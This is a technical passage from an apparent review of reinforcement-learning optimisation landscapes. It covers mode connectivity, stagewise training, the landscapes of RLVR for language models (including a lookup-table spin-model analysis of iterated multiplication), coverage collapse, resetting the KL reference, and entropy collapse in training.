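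Such valleys do not show that the superlevel sets are disconnected. For example, in a two-layer network whose output is the product of its two weights, the weights (10, 0.1) and (0.1, 10) both give an output of 1, but the point halfway between them gives 25.5. A curved path joins the first two points and keeps the output at 1. *Understanding Mode Connectivity via Parameter Space Symmetry* (2025) proves that the barrier on a straight line between two solutions can be arbitrarily high for networks with activations such as leaky ReLU, the kind the connectedness theorem allows.

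Rahn and colleagues suggest that each run specialises in one family of behaviours. The supervised-learning literature offers a simpler explanation. Two runs can learn the same behaviour with their hidden units in a different order, and averaging their weights then mixes unrelated units. According to *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* (2026), straight lines between trained networks usually avoid high loss only if the networks share the early part of their training, or if the units of one are first reordered to match the other. Rahn and colleagues did not reorder the units, so their experiment cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

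Researchers who study other kinds of networks look for curved paths instead. *Connecting Independently Trained Modes via Layer-Wise Connectivity* (2025), for example, connects networks trained from different random seeds without reordering their units. None of the policy experiments above includes such a search, and Jabs and colleagues list the connectivity of policy optimisation paths as future work. The measurements therefore leave open whether the theorem's conclusion holds at practical widths.

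### Training that pauses and jumps

Even on a smooth landscape, training may stay at one level of return for a long time. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues, 2026) describes training a network with 15 convolutional layers to steer a mouse to a piece of cheese on an 11×11 grid. The team used plain REINFORCE without a baseline, and placed the cheese in the top-left corner in some episodes and anywhere on the grid in the others. The problem has 14,520 states, few enough for them to compute the return of each policy exactly. For this many states, the connectedness theorem would require 29,040 units in the first layer.

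With γ = 0.98 and the cheese in a random position in 60% of episodes, a typical run passes through three stages. At first the mouse moves up or left with equal probability, wherever the cheese is. Later it heads for the top-left corner and picks up the cheese if a shortest route to the corner passes through it. Finally it goes straight to the cheese. The return barely changes within a stage and rises quickly between stages. If training stopped in the middle stage, the mouse would often ignore cheese elsewhere on the grid. With γ = 0.99 and a random position in 60% or 70% of episodes, the runs skipped the middle stage.

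Elliott and colleagues explain the stages as a trade-off between performance and simplicity, which they measure with the *local learning coefficient* c. The volume of parameters near a solution whose return is within ε of the solution's return shrinks roughly like ε^c, so a low c means that many nearby parameters do almost equally well. Over 25 runs, the average estimates were 28, 126 and 329 in the three stages. The coefficient also fell slowly during the last stage while the policy hardly changed, which suggests that training was moving towards simpler networks with nearly the same behaviour.

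Their theorem concerns an idealised Bayesian learner, which spreads its belief over all parameters and updates it after each episode. After n episodes, this learner favours the region with the smallest value of

n · (shortfall from the best return) + c · log n.

The learner can therefore favour a simple but worse policy at first and switch to a better one later. Going from the first stage to the second raises c by about 98. If that change also lowered the shortfall by 0.1, the learner would switch after about 8,900 episodes.

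Gradient training is a different process, and Elliott and colleagues leave open how the two are related. The experiment confirms that c rises at each jump, but this does not establish that a preference for simplicity causes the pauses. The first-stage policy ignores the state, as the network in the two-state example does at its stationary point, so slow escape from a region with a tiny gradient could produce the same pattern. *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (2026) proves that such regions also arise in another architecture, since a transformer rewarded only for the final outcome of a long task starts training in an exponentially flat region.

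## Language models trained on checkable rewards

Many language models are now trained by *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR). The model receives a question, such as a mathematics problem, and writes its reasoning and answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. A program checks only the final answer and gives a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 otherwise. The return is therefore the probability of a correct answer, averaged over the questions.

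The state is the question and the tokens written so far, and the action is the next token. A model with separate probabilities for every state would belong to the full policy class, so any policy could be connected to an optimal one by a path along which the return never decreases. But every run starts from a question, never partway through a good solution, so gradient ascent can reach the same kind of plateau as in the long chain of Agarwal and colleagues. A real model also shares its parameters across all questions, so it belongs to a restricted class, where suboptimal local maxima are possible.

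Engineers often describe an RLVR run that stops improving as stuck in a local optimum. *RAGEN* (2025) reports an example in agents that play small games. The agents were trained with PPO or with GRPO, a variant that scores several answers to the same question against each other. They improved early at the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban but later collapsed into repeating memorised reasoning.

*Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) uses the term "spurious local optima" for models that give a wrong answer with full confidence. Strictly, that state is a softmax plateau, where the gradient is tiny but still points towards the right answer. If that answer has a probability of one in a million, only about one in 2,000 batches of 512 answers contains it, and the other batches provide no signal. True local maxima are harder to find because one has to rule out every improving direction, which is possible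 for small enough toy problems.

### Multiplying a sequence of symbols

Rubin and Ringel (2026), in *RLVR Landscapes for Iterated Multiplications Can Be Benign*, give the model T symbols from an alphabet of size q and a table B that defines the product of any two. The model has to multiply from left to right:

s₁ = x₁, s₂ = B[s₁, x₂], and so on up to s_T.

The model writes one token per symbol and earns 1 if the last token equals s_T. The intermediate tokens earn nothing, but the model needs them to store the running product. Each symbol occurs exactly once in every row and column of B, which makes the operation a *quasigroup*, or a group if it is also associative. The tests use the parity of a string of bits, addition modulo 5 and an irregular quasigroup with five symbols. Rubin and Ringel intend this setup as a simplified picture of a pretrained model that has the individual skills and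 must learn to combine them.

The policy is a lookup table. In the simplest version, each entry depends only on the step number, the current symbol and the previous token. The model cannot access earlier symbols, so its own tokens are its only memory. An *untied* table has separate entries for each step, and a *tied* table uses the same entries at all steps. For q = 5 and T = 8, the simplest untied table has 180 entries.

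### Policies as spins

Rubin and Ringel translate this problem into a *spin model*, which physicists use to describe magnets. A spin model has many sites, each in one of q states, and assigns an energy to every configuration of the sites. At temperature τ, a configuration's probability is proportional to exp(−energy/τ). In the translation, each table entry is a site, each deterministic policy is a configuration, and the energy is minus the policy's return.

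A run consults each entry of an untied table at most once. It therefore makes no difference whether the policy draws each token when it needs it or draws a complete deterministic table before the run. This gives a ceiling on the return plus an entropy bonus of weight τ on every entry:

J(π) + τ · Σ_c H(π_c) ≤ τ · log Σ_σ exp(J(σ)/τ).

Here c runs over the table entries, H is the entropy and σ runs over all deterministic tables. For parity, Rubin and Ringel compute the right-hand side exactly. They also find that the return of a deterministic table is

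J = ½ + ½ · μ₁ · μ₂ · … · μ_T.

The factor μ_t is 1 if step t updates the running parity correctly, −1 if the step always gives the opposite parity, and 0 if it loses the information. Because the return is linear in each entry, the formula also holds for stochastic policies, where μ_t can take any value between −1 and 1.

With two bits the return is ½ + ½·μ₁·μ₂. One perfect policy has μ₁ = μ₂ = 1. The other has μ₁ = μ₂ = −1, where the first token reports the opposite of the first bit and the second step corrects for it. Any path between them crosses μ₁ = 0, where the return is ½, so the superlevel sets above ½ are disconnected. There is also a suboptimal stationary point at μ₁ = μ₂ = 0. The landscape therefore lacks both of the properties that usually explain the success of gradient methods, yet every policy has a path to a perfect one along which the return never falls.

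The same formula produces a plateau for longer strings. With ten bits and every μ_t equal to 0.1, the return exceeds chance by only 5 × 10⁻¹¹. More than 99% of the deterministic tables for ten bits have a return of exactly ½, and 512 of the 2³⁸ are perfect.

### An upward route from every table

Rubin and Ringel prove that such a route exists for every quasigroup if the table is untied, each entry is conditioned on the current symbol and the previous token, and the inputs are independent and uniform. From any deterministic table, a finite sequence of single-entry changes leads to a perfect table without ever lowering the return. Because the return is linear in each entry, straight lines between successive tables form a continuous path along which the return never falls. Starting from a stochastic policy, one can first move the entries one at a time to their best tokens, which also never lowers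 the return.

Adding two numbers modulo 3 illustrates the proof. Suppose the possible intermediate tokens are a, b and c, and the policy writes a if the first number is 0, b if it is 1 or 2, and never c. After a it always answers correctly. After b it guesses whether the first number was 1 or 2 and is right half the time. After c it would answer at random. Its return is (1 + ½ + ½)/3 = 2/3.

No small change improves this policy. Writing c instead of b lowers the chance of success from 1/2 to 1/3, and favouring 1 over 2 after b helps when the first number is 1 as much as it hurts when it is 2. The entries for c have zero gradient because no run reaches them. But they can be changed without changing the return, so that after c the policy answers as if the first number were 2. Writing c when the first number is 2 then raises the return to 5/6. The policy now writes b only when the first number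 is 1, so correcting the answers after b raises the return to 1.

The general proof repeats this repair. A *collision* occurs when inputs with different running products lead to the same token, and the proof starts with the first step that has one. Since the earlier tokens identify the running product, the proof can set each entry at this step to the best token for its product. There are q products and q tokens, so if two products share a token, some other token is unused. The proof sets the entries for the unused token to the best possible continuation, which does not lower the reward, and then moves one of the two products to that token. After at most T rounds no collisions remain, and the proof can correct the answers at the last step one entry at a time.

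Rubin and Ringel summarise this as a landscape without suboptimal local maxima. By the usual definition, however, the policy with return 2/3 is a flat local maximum, like the trapped policies in the chain where going right costs 1/4. The theorem shows that such maxima always have an exit, but gradient ascent cannot find an exit that begins with changes to entries no run visits.

### Where exact updates stall

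The experiments compare two ways of improving a table. Random search proposes a new token for one entry at a time and accepts every change that doesn't lower the return. A tabular version of RLVR moves a random 30% of the entries 30% of the way towards their best response to the rest of the table, with almost no entropy bonus. Both use exact returns over all inputs. The results table shows how many runs reached a return of exactly 1. In its last column, the RLVR updates also redraw 2% of the entries at random every ten iterations, for 100 cycles.

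| Task, untied tables | Random search | Exact updates | Exact updates with resets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parity, length 10 | 100 of 100 | 100 of 100 | 100 of 100 |
| Addition modulo 5, length 8 | 60 of 60 | 17 of 60 | 59 of 60 |
| Quasigroup, length 8 | 60 of 60 | 23 of 60 | 60 of 60 |
| Quasigroup, three wider windows, lengths 3 to 6 | 36 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 36 of 36 |
| Quasigroup, three symbols of look-ahead, length 7 | 12 of 12 | 0 of 12 | 0 of 12 |

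When two tokens are equally good, the exact updates split the probability evenly between them and stay there, as the policy with return 2/3 does after token b. Random search keeps moving among equally good tables, and its changes to unused entries sometimes make further improvement possible. Resets have a similar effect, raising the average return from 0.76 to 0.94 in the last row. A larger entropy bonus also worked for the three wider windows, where 32 of 36 runs became perfect at the best bonus weights, but it made no clear difference to the other stalled tasks.

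Random search can't practically replace training, because it needs the exact return of every candidate table. Its success shows that a method able to move freely through regions of constant return can easily find points where the return starts to increase.

### Shared tables and correlated inputs

The proof requires that changing unused entries doesn't affect the return. With a tied table, a token that no run writes at step 3 may be in use at step 5, so changing its entries can lower the return. Rubin and Ringel ran random search 12 times on a tied table with 4,525 entries, and every run stopped short of the optimum, at returns between 0.83 and 0.98. From ten of the end points, an exhaustive search through all equally good neighbours, and their neighbours in turn, found no way to a higher return. These traps are common but shallow, because escaping one requires failing on only a few more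 input sequences.

Correlated inputs break a different step of the proof. The current symbol helps predict the next ones, so two inputs with the same running product may need different continuations, and giving them the same token can reduce reward. Rubin and Ringel tested parity with bits that mostly repeat the previous one. They checked all 1.1 billion tables for length 8 and found 35 million local maxima, of which only 2,432 could not be left without losing reward. Random search still ended at one of these 2,432 in about one run in eight. These policies are shortcuts that ignore one or two bits and are right 90% or 82% of the time. To leave one, a learner has to temporarily lose 2.6 to 4 percentage points.

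Language models meet both conditions to some degree. They use the same weights at every position, and text contains many correlations that make shortcuts effective.

### From tables to a transformer

Rubin and Ringel then tested whether the upward paths that exist for untied tables also exist for a transformer with 791,296 parameters. For inputs of length 6, they took sequences of tables that random search had passed through on its way to a perfect table. They trained the network to copy each table in turn, starting from the weights for the previous one, and measured the return along the straight line between successive weights. In 159 of 180 steps, the return never fell below its value at the worse end. In the other 21, it fell below that value by at most about 0.002, or 35 of the 15,625 possible inputs. None of these drops occurred in the 60 steps closest to a solution.

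The network is therefore flexible enough to follow the route. But it received the correct token at every position, for each table in turn, so the experiment does not test whether policy gradients would find the route from the final reward alone.

Training from that reward was much harder. The team used REINFORCE with a curriculum that began with one symbol and added another whenever accuracy passed 90%. According to *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics*, one reason for such a schedule is that a reward at the end of a long task becomes useful when training stays close to what the model can already do. With entropy bonuses of weight 0.1 or less, no run stayed accurate beyond two symbols, and all were at chance on length 8. With a weight of 0.3, five of eight runs on addition modulo 5 and three of eight on the quasigroup exceeded 95% accuracy on length 8, and the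 best runs reached lengths of 18 and 20 through the curriculum. Accuracy on parity stayed at chance.

A weight of 0.3 is 10 to 100 times larger than is common, and the best weight depends on the task. At a weight of 1, all five runs on addition modulo 5 and two of five on parity succeeded, but performance on the quasigroup task fell back to chance.

### Losing the best answer while the reward rises

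Unlike the toy transformer, which starts from random weights, a pretrained model usually gives the right answer some of the time already. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* examines whether training preserves this advantage. It treats each complete response as one arm of a bandit with softmax scores, and measures *coverage* by the expected number of samples needed to see a best response. In its main example, the best response has reward 1 and starts with probability 1/6. A second response has reward 1 − 3ε, where ε is the desired accuracy, and starts with probability 1/3. About 1/ε responses with reward 0 share the remaining probability.

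Gradient ascent with exact gradients first reduces the probability of the best response to order e^(−1/(4√ε)), although the average reward rises at every step. This is the self-trapping that Mei and Osband describe, with the second response as the favourite. There are so many worthless responses that each has a tiny probability, so gradient ascent hardly lowers their scores. Their total probability falls mainly because the second response's score rises.

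With a step size of 0.2, the theorem implies that reaching accuracy ε takes at least

- 1 step for ε = 0.01,
- about 680 steps for ε = 0.001,
- about 57 billion steps for ε = 0.0001.

About six samples from the original model would have been enough to see the best response. Penalising the policy for moving away from that model does not prevent the collapse, because a penalty weak enough to allow a final accuracy of ε pulls the policy back only after the best response has become exponentially rare.

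This construction requires a response that is almost as good as the best, and no such response exists when the checker gives a reward of only 0 or 1. For a single question, the probability of a best response then equals the return, so with exact gradients and a separate score for each response, that probability cannot fall while the return rises.

Rewards are again graded if the model chooses a style of reasoning that succeeds only some of the time. *Reshaping Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) analyses this case, again with tabular policies. If the model's initial accuracy exceeds the success rate of every style except the best one, the best style gains probability steadily. Otherwise a second-best style can gain as well, and convergence can be very slow. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) describes a similar sequence for sampled updates, in which likely but inferior answers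 gain probability first and a rare better one recovers only if training continues long enough to sample it.

### Resetting the reference

The remedy in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* is to apply a strong penalty but measure it from the model's own recent state. Every so often, the current policy π_t becomes the new reference. Until the next reset, the learner maximises

J(π) − KL(π‖π_t)/η,

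whose best solution is π_t multiplied by exp(η·r) and normalised, where r is the reward. With exact solutions, each reset is a natural policy gradient step, so the best response gains probability every time. After T resets the gap to the best return is at most log C/(η·T), where C is the original model's coverage.

The objective between resets is not concave in the parameters θ, but the paper proves a substitute for softmax policies with linear scores. If the reward is also linear in the features, then

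gap ≤ ½ · max(π*/π) · ∇J·(θ* − θ),

where the gap and the gradient refer to the penalised objective, and π* is its best solution, with parameters θ*. A concave function satisfies this inequality without the first two factors. The ratio max(π*/π) plays the same role as 1/π(a*) in the softmax inequality of Mei and colleagues. A sufficiently strong penalty keeps the ratio below e⁴, about 55, throughout. The number of gradient steps then grows like 1/ε³ instead of exponentially. The theorem tolerates small errors in each round, and for most questions the best responses keep at least half their original probability.

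The paper's only experiment is a bandit with 102 responses, of which one has a reward of 1, another 0.8 and the rest 0. With exact gradients, training took 7,364 steps to reach an average reward of 0.99 when the reference was fixed, 2,911 when it was reset every 100 steps, and 520 when it was reset every 10. Some language model developers already reset the reference, and the paper cites DeepSeek-R1 and ProRL as examples. The theory treats each response as a single unit and leaves out its token-by-token structure.

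### Evidence from pretrained models

Pretrained models can lose solutions during RLVR. *The Invisible Leash* (2025) tracks a DeepSeek model with 1.5 billion parameters on a set of Olympiad problems. Between steps 30 and 300, the number of problems that only the trained model could solve fell from 13 to 5, while the number that only the original model could solve rose from 22 to 61. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) also finds that losses on some problems can outweigh gains on others, even when the model gets 256 attempts at each problem.

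These results resemble coverage collapse, but sampling noise or interference between questions that share parameters could produce the same losses. *Beyond Mode-Seeking RL* (2026) describes a case where the landscape does not cause the loss of variety. In language models that generate text by diffusion, many paths lead to the same answer and earn the same reward, so the return is flat across them. If sampling favours one path early on, that path receives more updates and displaces the others.

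Researchers also monitor the entropy of the next token. *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization* (2026) reports that it often falls early in training and continues towards zero. In a search agent described in *What Broke & Why* (2026), it fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 steps as the agent stopped exploring. A model should become less random as it learns, so *Long-MDR* (2026) treats falling entropy as a failure only when the reward has also stopped rising. When both happen, its training procedure returns to an earlier checkpoint and continues with a stronger entropy bonus and a lower learning rate. In the runs of *Diagnosing and Stabilizing RLVR Training through Entropy Dynamics* (2026), entropy instead rose sharply when reward collapsed, and suppressing the tokens expected to raise entropy most made training more stable.

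The very strong bonus that rescued the toy transformer is unlikely to transfer to models with large vocabularies. When one token choice decides whether the reward is 1 or 0, the best regularised policy with a bonus weight of 0.3 makes the right token 28 times as likely as any wrong one. This gives the right token 87.5% of the probability in a vocabulary of five tokens, but 0.06% in a vocabulary of 50,000. *PAEC* (2026) also objects that uniform bonuses can move probability to unlikely tokens, and applies the bonus only at positions that matter for later reasoning. Rubin and Ringel themselves expect bonuses as strong as theirs to damage pretrained models.

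Their traps may carry over to language models better than their remedy does, especially the traps caused by correlated inputs. A shortcut that is right 90% of the time has a barrier of several percentage points around it, and pretraining supplies many such shortcuts. The traps caused by shared tables matter less if their barriers stay as low as in the toy problem, because noise might carry a run past them. In a batch of 512 answers at 90% accuracy, the sampling error of the measured reward is about 1.3 percentage points, hundreds of times the reward lost by failing on three of the 78,125 possible inputs.
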